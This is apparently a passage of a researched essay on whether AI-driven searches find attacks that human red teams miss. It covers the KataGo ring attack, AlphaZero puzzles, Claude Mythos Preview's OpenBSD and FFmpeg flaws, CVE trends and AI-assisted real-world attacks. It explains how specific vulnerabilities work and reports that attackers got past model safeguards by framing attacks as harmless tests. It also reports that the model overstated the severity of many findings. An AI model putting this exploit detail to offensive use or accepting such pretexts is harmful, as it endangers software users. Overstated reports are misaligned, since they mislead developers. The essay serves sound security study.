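Understanding the attack didn't make it easy to defend against. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against one version of KataGo. The researchers then trained the adversary further, adding about half as much computing power as they had first used. It won 47% of 400 games against the retrained KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo searched 100,000. It still relied on a ring, in a slightly different way. KataGo's extra training had increased the computing power needed to beat it, and Wang and colleagues think that much more of this training might make an attack impractical.

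### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go attack was simple enough for people to learn from a few games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* whether people could also learn subtler ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if learning it helped another program choose better moves, and if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones. They then made chess puzzles from these patterns. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup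 on the other side of the board.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles of this kind before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may exceed what people know but still be within their grasp.

The second half of that conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The first filter removed any pattern that was hard to teach to another program, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn. The study also looked only for patterns with a simple mathematical form and had only four students. Those students were about as well prepared as any human could be, and a red team may not be as good at its job as they are at chess.

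The reason the players had missed the ideas may be more useful to a red team. The new ideas often combined familiar ones in ways that went against the usual principles of chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and then don't consider other ideas there. Their term "super-human knowledge" covers both new facts and new ways of reasoning from old ones. In chess it must mostly mean the second, because every player knows all the rules. Worked examples helped the grandmasters, who had nothing left to learn about the rules.

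### What the searches needed

All these searches needed some kind of partial credit. In Thompson's early attempts, which failed, the score depended only on whether the output crossed a fixed voltage. Layzell's first runs also failed until he rewarded any strong output, which later made the radio possible. A new Go adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues started it against older, weaker versions. AutoCAT's learner had only a few possible answers, so random guesses sometimes earned a reward.

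Many real targets don't reveal how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. If a server rejects every wrong password in the same way, a search can't tell which guesses to improve on. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can sometimes measure progress another way, as fuzzers do when they keep any input that reaches new code. A private copy also lets the attacker fail many times without being noticed. Thompson ran 250,000 trials of five seconds each on his own chip, but the same number of failed attacks on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

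The people who set up a search can also limit what it finds. AutoCAT could only time memory reads, so it could not have discovered a leak through power use. Its experiments used small caches, and people had to extend the results to larger ones. The circuit experiments ran every test on real hardware, so the search could exploit any of the hardware's physical effects. This is probably why they produced the strangest results.

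None of these programs began with much knowledge, so they don't test the argument from breadth. They do show that an attacker can find something outside the specialists' list without knowing more than the specialists. The Go adversary, for example, played worse than most amateurs. A language model, by contrast, has read an enormous amount but usually makes far fewer attempts, and its results could be better or worse than those of a blind search.

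Solutions from this kind of search can also be fragile. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Thompson's best circuit scored about 7% lower in a different corner of the same chip, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The Go adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it hadn't trained against, but people who had learned the ring attack could beat both consistently.

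## Old flaws that models found in heavily examined software

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in programs that experts and fuzzers had examined for decades. These cases are closer to the original worry than Go or cache timing, because the model has broad technical knowledge and some of its targets were far harder than a university network that still accepted factory passwords.

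### One short prompt and many runs

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access. They gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program" and left it to work alone. In a typical run, the model read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. It finished with either a report demonstrating a flaw or a statement that it had found none.

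Many runs with the same prompt would often find the same flaws, so the researchers told each run to focus on a different file. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. The runs began with the highest-rated files. Afterwards, a separate copy of the model read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and interesting, which filtered out flaws that would affect hardly anyone.

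Carlini and colleagues mostly describe memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. They focused on these because critical software is full of code that allows them, the team knew them well, and a standard tool called AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically. They also reasoned that people had already removed the easy ones from well-audited programs. Focusing on them was a sensible way to find real flaws, though a poor way to find flaws that people wouldn't recognise. Most findings were of a type the team already understood, and a second copy of the model, and usually a human reviewer, had to accept each one before it was reported to the program's developers.

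### Two harmless-looking mistakes in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for strict security. The flaw was in its handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. The receiving computer tells the sender which parts of the data have arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver report separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender has to resend only the gap. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

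The sender keeps a chain of the gaps it knows about. When a new report arrives, the code goes through the chain, shrinks or deletes any gaps the report fills, and adds any new gap the report reveals to the end. Carlini and colleagues explain two mistakes in this code.

1. The code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, since a claim to have received bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a claim to have received bytes 1 to 10.
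2. If a single report deleted the only gap and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to a chain that no longer existed, and the computer crashed. This looks impossible. To delete the gap, the range has to start at or before the beginning of the gap. To add one, it has to start beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, which comes later.

Integer overflow lets one number meet both conditions. TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit integers, which start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked the sign of the result. This works when the numbers are close together, as 1 o'clock clearly follows 12 o'clock. It fails when they are half a cycle apart, because 6 o'clock is as much before 12 as after it. Genuine connections never produce such a distance, but the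 missing check let an attacker claim one. The same number could then be treated as both before the gap and after the highest acknowledged byte.

An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine over the network, but not to read its data or take control of it. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD. OpenBSD's notice of 25 March 2026, which Willison quotes on his weblog, lists the patch as a "reliability fix".

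### A reserved number in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a library that many browsers, phones and streaming services use to play or convert video. In the H.264 video format, each frame is divided into one or more slices, which are made up of small square blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes reads the neighbouring block, but only if both are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to.

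The entries in this table could hold numbers only up to 65,535, but the slice counter could go much higher. The program initially filled the table with 65,535 to mean that no slice owned the block yet. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never came near that value. But in a frame with enough slices, one of them was number 65,535. FFmpeg then treated an empty entry as a neighbour in the same slice and wrote outside the memory it had set aside.

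The reserved number dates from 2003, but a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give defenders early access to the model, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line works correctly for every slice number in normal use, so tests on more or less normal video don't show what happens at slice 65,535.

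Carlini and colleagues don't rate this flaw as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### The price of a search

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

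The university experiment priced a professional's time at $60 an hour. At that rate, $20,000 buys about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Nobody seems to have paid an expert to spend eight weeks on the same OpenBSD code. Without that comparison, the costs show that many organisations can afford the search, but not that the model is better at it than a person.

### Whether reviewers lacked effort or knowledge

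Niels Provos, a security researcher, introduced the OpenBSD flaw when he added the SACK code in November 1998. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls that he reviewed the code, committed it and forgot about it. He was already experienced. Two years earlier, he had discovered an attack that depended on how one program removed a network option before another program could see it. No one would find that flaw by looking at either program alone. He very probably knew every fact that the SACK flaw depends on, including how TCP sequence numbers wrap around.

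The flaw survived for 27 years, which may make the failure to find it look worse than it was. Reviewers tend to concentrate on new code, and nobody has counted the hours spent on these lines after 1998.

In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos (2026) describes how he also reproduced the discovery. An automated workflow based on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the bug by reading the code but didn't demonstrate it. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a fuzzer for the relevant function, with some guidance from Provos. The fuzzer triggered the bug in seconds, although only two of 4.3 billion sequence numbers would do so. Fuzzers are old technology, so a person with the same idea could have done this years ago. But the idea was the hard part, and Provos already knew which function to test.

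Finding the FFmpeg flaw took even less specialised knowledge. Programmers have long used reserved values and know that a real value can collide with one. To notice this collision, a reviewer had to compare the size of the counter with the size of the table's entries and check how the program filled the table. But the reviewer also had to suspect that a frame might contain tens of thousands of slices.

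Experts recognised both flaws once they saw them. The developers had patched both before Anthropic announced them, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the FFmpeg project thanked Anthropic for sending working patches. Someone told only that the OpenBSD attack required a number to be both smaller and larger than another might have dismissed it, but a reminder about overflow would have been enough, and OpenBSD developers already understand overflow. Both flaws therefore seem to have been missed through lack of effort, if effort includes looking in the right place with the right suspicion.

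Carlini and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the FFmpeg case, writing that it points to the "qualitative difference" that advanced language models provide, because every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw. The claim is well supported for fuzzers, since the model read the code and could detect that the value 65,535 had two meanings. Human reviewers also read code, though, and compared with them the model seems to have done familiar work more persistently. That persistence could itself make a qualitative difference, since a thousand patient reviewers may find flaws that a few tired ones never would, even if none of the thousand knows anything unusual.

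### Other models on the same flaws

If older or smaller models can find the same flaws, superhuman knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Several outsiders tested this after the announcement. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant code to eight small or open-weight models. Vidoc Security tested two publicly available commercial models. Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding flaws, and Vidoc is a security vendor, so both had a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need Anthropic's restricted model.

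| Test | Models | Starting point | Result on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provos | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.6 | The old code, plus some human guidance | Found, then demonstrated on a running system |
| Fort | Eight small or open-weight models | The isolated code | One recovered the whole chain of mistakes and one most of it |
| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Sections of code that another agent had chosen | Reproduced |

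The successful model in Fort's test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, uses only about 5 billion of its parameters at a time, which is strong evidence that the facts needed to understand the flaw are widely available. DeepSeek R1 ruled out the possibility that the numbers could wrap around, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Both models were given the faulty code and still missed the flaw, so the difficulty lay in working through the consequences.

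A far more dangerous flaw was easier to detect. Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old mistake in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an outsider take complete control of a machine through its file-sharing service. The code copied data from the network into a space that could be too small for it, which is one of the oldest kinds of memory error. All eight of Fort's models spotted the mistake in the isolated function.

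However, a critic pointed out that one of these models also reported a flaw in the fixed code. Fort retested six of them on that version, three times each. Three raised a false alarm every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Some of the earlier success may reflect a tendency to call any suspicious code vulnerable. This objection is weaker for the OpenBSD flaw, where a good answer had to explain a specific chain of events.

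In all these tests, the testers also knew that a flaw existed and roughly where it was, whereas Anthropic's search had to cover a whole operating system. Fort acknowledges that his experiments don't test autonomous discovery. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reports that small models also detected the FreeBSD flaw when a simple program ran them over whole codebases. The OpenBSD flaw is harder, and the follow-up mentions only unconfirmed "bug candidates" there. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models*, an automated summary of Vidoc's work, says the public models only partly reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

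Provos reports one result that didn't rely on hindsight. He ran his workflow on a different, widely used library with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, which found an 18-year-old flaw. He withheld the library's name while its developers prepared a fix, so readers can't check the result. Lbath, Suri and colleagues looked more broadly, reviewing more than 50,000 sources for NIST and two universities. They conclude in their preprint, *SoK* (2026), that AI agents had found, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025, several months before Anthropic's announcement.

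Mythos Preview may still have an advantage in turning flaws into attacks, where it did far better than its predecessor. Fort asked his models how to fit a long attack on FreeBSD into the limited space available. None suggested the solution Mythos Preview had used, though several suggested others, which he didn't test. He thinks this kind of creative engineering sets the stronger model apart.

### The views of Firefox's and curl's developers

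Mozilla judged that elite researchers could have found all 271 Firefox flaws, but it also says it has seen no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. On this account, the model finds the same kinds of flaws as the best human researchers and is about as good at finding them, but it is much less scarce. Mozilla says these researchers find what fuzzers miss largely by reasoning through the source code, which is slow and depends on a few experts.

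Firefox already had an internal red team, years of fuzzing and considerable outside attention. Mozilla says a single flaw of this sort would have been a "red-alert" in 2025. A search with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws, and one later release fixed 271. If Mozilla is right about what people can find, its knowledge gap was close to zero, at least compared with the best researchers, but people had found a much smaller share of the findable flaws than its record suggested.

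Mythos Preview produced less dramatic results on curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report he received in May after someone else used the model to scan the program's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team judged that three were false alarms about documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs, with barely any false alarms.

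Stenberg concludes that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, and he sees no sign that it finds more advanced flaws than earlier tools did. But those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. He thinks highly of AI code analysis in general and says it finds far more than traditional tools did. In his experience, it finds new instances of known kinds of error, and he has not seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability.

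Stenberg's list of what the AI tools do well gives the best hint of a real difference in knowledge. The tools can use details of other developers' libraries and of the protocols curl implements to detect where curl's code misuses a library or contradicts a specification. These details are all public, but curl supports many protocols and over 110 operating systems, and few reviewers can know them all. A particular team might well miss a flaw that depends on a dull detail of a rarely used protocol because nobody on the team knows that detail. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the findings were like this.

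### Independent checks and missing findings

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update from that month reports that six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

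Most of the serious findings are real, but the model overstated the severity of about 31% of those. Its ratings had looked more accurate in an April check, when reviewers agreed with them exactly in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic projects from the larger check that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming that the 4,450 unassessed findings are as likely to be real and that severe as those already assessed. The total may be lower, because Carlini and colleagues say they send the most severe findings to human reviewers first.

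Developers rate the findings as less severe than the model does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Among findings that both the model and the developers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way. An outside firm also rated another FFmpeg flaw medium where the model had rated it critical, according to Anthropic's ledger entry *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*.

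The ledger covered only 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Developers had fixed 202 of those 2,736, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245, which leads Garrity to doubt the company's claim that more than 90% of its findings are real. Comparing fixes with withdrawals is too harsh, because developers can reject a bad report in a day but may need weeks to fix a real flaw, and 2,096 reports were still waiting for a fix. At the developers' request, Anthropic had also sent more than a thousand reports without checking them first. Garrity's better complaint is that the numbers are inconsistent, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as the ledger.

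The ledger also lists 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people, possibly using other models, had evidently found at least some of these independently, which is evidence against the idea that the flaws were beyond human reach.

All the detailed cases come from the small minority of findings that Anthropic has published. As of April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the findings, and Anthropic keeps unpatched flaws secret so that attackers can't use them. For some of the unpublished flaws, it has released cryptographic fingerprints that will let outsiders check later that it hasn't altered the reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the refusal to release details a big problem and finds something "fishy" about how few flaws had been patched. Secrecy is standard practice for unpatched flaws, but it means that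 the published sample may be unrepresentative. Simple flaws are probably easier to explain and fix, so any strange ones could still be unpublished.

Nobody knows how many flaws Mythos Preview missed. Lbath and colleagues grade AI systems by the share of their reports that are correct because the number of missed flaws is unknown. The security company Theori says its AI product found twelve vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and FFmpeg that weren't in Anthropic's announcement. These may be among Anthropic's unpublished findings, so they don't prove that Mythos Preview missed them. The overlap between the two companies' full lists could be used to estimate the total number of flaws roughly, as biologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches, but only Anthropic has its full list.

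A few weeks after the Mythos scan, curl's next release already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, and the scan had found one of them. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the other eleven were in the code that Mythos Preview had read.

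## What public vulnerability records and real attacks show

The published findings of Mythos Preview are a small selection that one company made from one model's work. Public records cover many more finders and far more software. The main one is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, where software makers and other authorised organisations publish a numbered entry for each vulnerability they disclose. Entries usually give the vulnerability's type and severity, and sometimes credit the finder.

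### A count of 300,000 records

In a November 2026 preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Lbath and colleagues analysed 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. They added the dates of about 1,400 private reports of flaws to developers, several collections of public exploit code, and the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

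Another part of the study charts how independently AI systems have found and fixed flaws in real software. AI agents did much of the research for it. Language models screened 53,057 sources, and agents read in full the 1,100 that seemed most likely to affect the results. The agents had to quote a source for every value they recorded. A script found 99.6% of these quotations word for word in the sources, so few could have been invented, though the agents may still have misread what they quoted.

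Two of the authors then checked the chart by scoring 16 parts of it themselves, and they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only 10. After they spelled out their scoring rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed with the agents on 107 of the 119 entries they kept. The second check was weaker because the authors were reviewing the agents' answers instead of scoring from scratch. The counts of CVE records depend much less on the agents, since anyone can download the list and repeat the counts.

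### What changed in 2026

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records published, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share with a critical or high severity score | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |

The number of records more than doubled in a year, and the monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records that developers issue for their own software grew fastest, by a factor of 2.8, compared with at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) describes a narrower count by the research group Epoch AI, in which significant flaws at some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen a month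 a few years ago to about 600.

These totals measure how many flaws people disclosed, not how surprising the flaws were. A company could produce the same increase by running a familiar kind of search ten times as often. The increase extended to every class of vulnerability, which makes more searching a more likely explanation than a new kind of attack. But the classes are so broad that a memory error any student could exploit is counted with one that experts thought nobody could exploit.

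Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 credit an AI system as the finder, and growth in those records accounts for about 4% of the overall increase. AI's true share is surely higher, because more than half of the 2026 records credit nobody, and few of the others name the finder's tools. So although the increase came in a year when models became much better at finding flaws, the records can't show how much of it the models caused.

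Records with an AI finder were about as likely to be rated critical or high severity as other records from the same organisations. This gives no sign that the models were finding a different sort of flaw. The comparison is a poor test, though, because severity measures the damage a flaw could do rather than how hard it was to anticipate, and because many of the other records probably describe AI-assisted finds too.

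The ages of the flaws are more direct evidence of what people miss. Between July and October 2026, among the flaws that Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe ones at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. Everyone who had examined that code over the decade had missed them, though in many cases hardly anyone may have looked. The researchers could date most of the flaws in Linux's kernel (the core of the operating system), but only 2% to 3% of those in other software. The share of old flaws among the dated ones grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so most of the increase came from a general rise in reports of flaws of every age.

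A flaw's age also doesn't explain why people missed it for so long. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, for example, depended on facts that the code's author very probably knew.

The figures on who finds flaws may matter more to a red team. Finders with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. The misuse safety case discussed at the start assumes that red-team members are more competent than the novices they stand in for. If newcomers with a model are finding flaws that established researchers missed, comparing the two groups' skills without the model isn't much use. However, the study counts names, so an experienced researcher with a new alias would count as a newcomer, as would a company that started crediting its product.

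Attackers don't seem to have sped up. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026 (through mid-July). The security firm Mandiant instead measures the mean time from patch to first observed attack. That fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, before the patch. But most of the fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software.

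A flat trend in CISA's catalogue is weak evidence against unanticipated attacks. The catalogue includes an attack only after someone has noticed it and traced it to a particular flaw, and defenders are least likely to do this for an attack they didn't think possible. Lbath and colleagues say it's impossible to tell from the records whether defenders have kept up, attackers aren't yet using models at scale, or attackers are using them in ways the catalogues miss.

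### How often two people find the same flaw

How often different people find the same flaw is more direct evidence about their search spaces. In a 2017 RAND report, Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Lbath and colleagues cite this figure to explain why developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within those 90 days is about 1.4%.

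The same rate helps explain why some flaws go undiscovered for so long, even if many people are able to find them. If every flaw had a 5.7% chance of discovery each year, 56% would remain undiscovered after ten years and about a fifth after 27. The real chance varies from flaw to flaw, which would leave even more undiscovered. The RAND figure also applies to flaws that someone had already found, and undiscovered ones may be harder to find.

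Other people had fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger first, about 0.7% of the findings it covered. This is another kind of small overlap, and the count excludes any flaws that others had found but not yet fixed.

It is tempting to read a small overlap as proof that the finders have different knowledge, but it could also mean that there are a great many flaws. Suppose Ana and Ben each find 100 flaws in a program and have five in common. If every flaw is equally easy for both of them, the method that ecologists use for counting fish puts the total at

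100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000.

Now suppose the program has only 400 flaws, 200 of a kind Ana tends to find and 200 of a kind Ben tends to find. Each finds 95 flaws of their usual kind and five of the other. The expected overlap within each kind is 95 × 5 / 200, or about 2.4, so across both kinds Ana and Ben would again find about five of the same flaws.

In the program with 2,000 flaws, Ana has found 5% of them and mainly needs more time. In the program with 400, she has found nearly half of the flaws that suit her but only 2.5% of those that suit Ben, and with more time she will mostly find the rest of hers. She can't tell from her overlap with Ben which program she is working on.

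A third finder could. Suppose Cleo has the same habits as Ana and also finds 100 flaws. She and Ana would share about five in the larger program but about 45 in the smaller one. People who use the same AI model are much like Ana and Cleo.

### The collisions of 2026

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed researchers who ran the same AI tools on the same code and separately reported the same flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. In March, another developer, Willy Tarreau, said that the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, and that most were valid. The project now treats flaws found with AI as public knowledge. SoylentNews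 quotes Torvalds's reasoning that if one person finds a bug with AI tools, "the chances are somebody else found it too".

Nobody has published the share of duplicates, so these accounts don't give a rediscovery rate to compare with RAND's. They do suggest that people with the same tools search in similar ways, so an owner who hires three teams that all use one model may get little more than one team's findings. But the knowledge gap depends on how often a model and an unaided human team find the same flaws, and duplicates among users of AI tools don't show that.

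A better-documented collision involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a web server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the underlying mistake. When PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data, it jumps straight to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October 2026.

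According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), on 11 August the security company Calif reported an attack and OpenAI independently identified the same cause. On 24 August the Google-owned security company Wiz reported a further route of attack, and on 18 September OpenAI reported another.

At RAND's rate, the chance that someone else would rediscover a given flaw within the 13 days between the Calif and Wiz reports is about 0.2%. One case can't overturn an average, particularly since flaws found twice are more likely to make the news than flaws found once. The finders were also less independent than they appear. OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) reports that Calif was working in a programme OpenAI runs and that both Calif and Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A new model may have helped several companies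 find the same flaw at about the same time.

### A flaw that experts had set aside

People had known about the PHP problem for years without seeing how dangerous it was. In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of one of the two flaws while fixing problems found in an outside security review. Nobody knew of a specific way to attack it, so clearer problems took priority, and the team then couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. Calif's chief executive said security researchers had flagged this type of flaw decades earlier but dismissed it as too hard to exploit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*.

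UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* reports that Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in the website software WordPress also affected a rival program, Drupal. After eight hours, the agent reported that it didn't, but that it had come across a problem in PHP. Tzadik at first assumed the model had made a mistake. Wiz's specialists then spent several days working out how the flaw behaved.

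Of the flaws models have helped to find, this one comes closest to an unrecognisable attack. It also resembles Dullien's examples, in which experts knew about a flaw but wrongly believed attackers couldn't use it. The fit isn't exact. PHP's developers had seen a fault but not a plan for exploiting it, and Tzadik may have doubted the agent simply because models raise so many false alarms.

The finders disagree about how much credit the models deserve. Wiz's co-founder said humans would probably never have found the flaw. Tzadik told WIRED, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, that an attacker couldn't have used it, "at least, not a human one". But Wiz also says a single researcher did in one week what would have taken a large team months. If so, a large team could have found the flaw, and people missed the attack for lack of effort or because nobody expected the effort to pay off.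 Wiz's parent company makes one of the models involved, so Wiz has a reason to emphasise the models' part.

Calif's account gives people a larger role. Its researcher, Ryan Austin, says he used no models or tools that others couldn't get. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. In this account, a human expert recognised the promising idea and the model did much of the work that had made it seem hopeless. Red teams can similarly narrow their search by ruling out attacks that would once have taken too long.

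### Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful

Small overlaps in what different finders discover bear on an older argument about how many vulnerabilities there are. In 2014, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that each fix noticeably reduces the number left for attackers, or so plentiful that finding and fixing them one at a time makes little difference.

Early studies disagreed about whether finding flaws in mature software leaves fewer to find, as Lbath and colleagues recount. Rescorla (2005) found no clear sign that it does, but Ozment and Schechter (2006) found that discoveries in OpenBSD declined after years of audits. Yet the flaw that Mythos Preview later found had been in OpenBSD since 1998. The decline therefore showed that auditors were running short of flaws they could find, but many others could still have remained.

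The argument has returned with the flood of reports in 2026. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once models have gone through all the existing code. Jake Williams, a security consultant, told WIRED that more long-lived bugs will surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Others think that fixing bugs one at a time will never get rid of them all. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI expects findings to rise sharply in the coming months.

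So far, the records show no sign that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out. The monthly total was still rising in October, as was the number of old, severe flaws in the software that Lbath and colleagues could date. But both sides would expect a rise while so many people are starting to search. Tracking how many new flaws a fixed amount of searching finds in the same code would be more informative. If that number fell from one year to the next, the supply would be running down, at least for that kind of search.

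That qualification matters because a stronger searcher can find more vulnerabilities in a program where few seemed to remain, as Firefox's developers found when they moved to a newer model. Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful may therefore depend on the searcher as well as the program.

A knowledge gap matters less if ordinary flaws are plentiful, because the red team will have missed many simple ways in and an attacker will have little need for unusual knowledge. It matters more if flaws are sparse and the owner has fixed the ones the team could find, because the few that remain are mostly ones the team couldn't find.

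### What attackers have used

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to discover a new vulnerability and tried to exploit it on a large scale, the first such case it had identified. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, and it let attackers who already had a valid password skip the second step of the login. Telegraph India says Google blocked the attack before the planned "mass exploitation event".

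This zero-day was a familiar type of flaw. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* explains that a developer had hard-coded an assumption about what to trust, which contradicted the program's own login rules. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably miss this mistake because the program keeps running normally. A person reading the code could understand it, and nothing in Google's description suggests that finding it took rare knowledge.

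The evidence of AI involvement is also stronger for the exploit than for the discovery. A language model seems to have written the attackers' script, which contained textbook-style explanatory comments, an invented severity score and unusually tidy code, all typical of such models. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The signs of AI authorship are easy to remove, so Google may be overlooking more careful attackers. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called the findings the likely "tip of the iceberg".

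In the other attacks in the May report, attackers used AI mainly to do familiar things with less effort. For example, two malware families used the old technique of hiding their real purpose with filler code, which in these cases was written by AI.

*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November, Google had seen both criminals and advanced hacking groups use systems of several cooperating AI agents to speed up multi-stage break-ins. Weaponising a flaw means building a working attack from it, and an attacker can do that with a flaw that has been public for years. Greater speed makes unpatched systems more dangerous, but attackers can move faster without using any attack that a red team would have failed to think of.

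Scale also seems to have been the advantage in another campaign. Hackers used models from three companies to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, according to Mother Jones, citing The Information. They got past some of the models' safeguards by presenting the attacks as harmless tests.

AI agents under test in July 2026 also used previously unknown flaws against outside systems, as Lbath and colleagues note.

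The AI-assisted discovery of the PHP flaws may have leaked to attackers. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on a decoy server on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of them. It could have been another independent discovery, but a leak is at least as plausible because several companies had known about the flaws for weeks.

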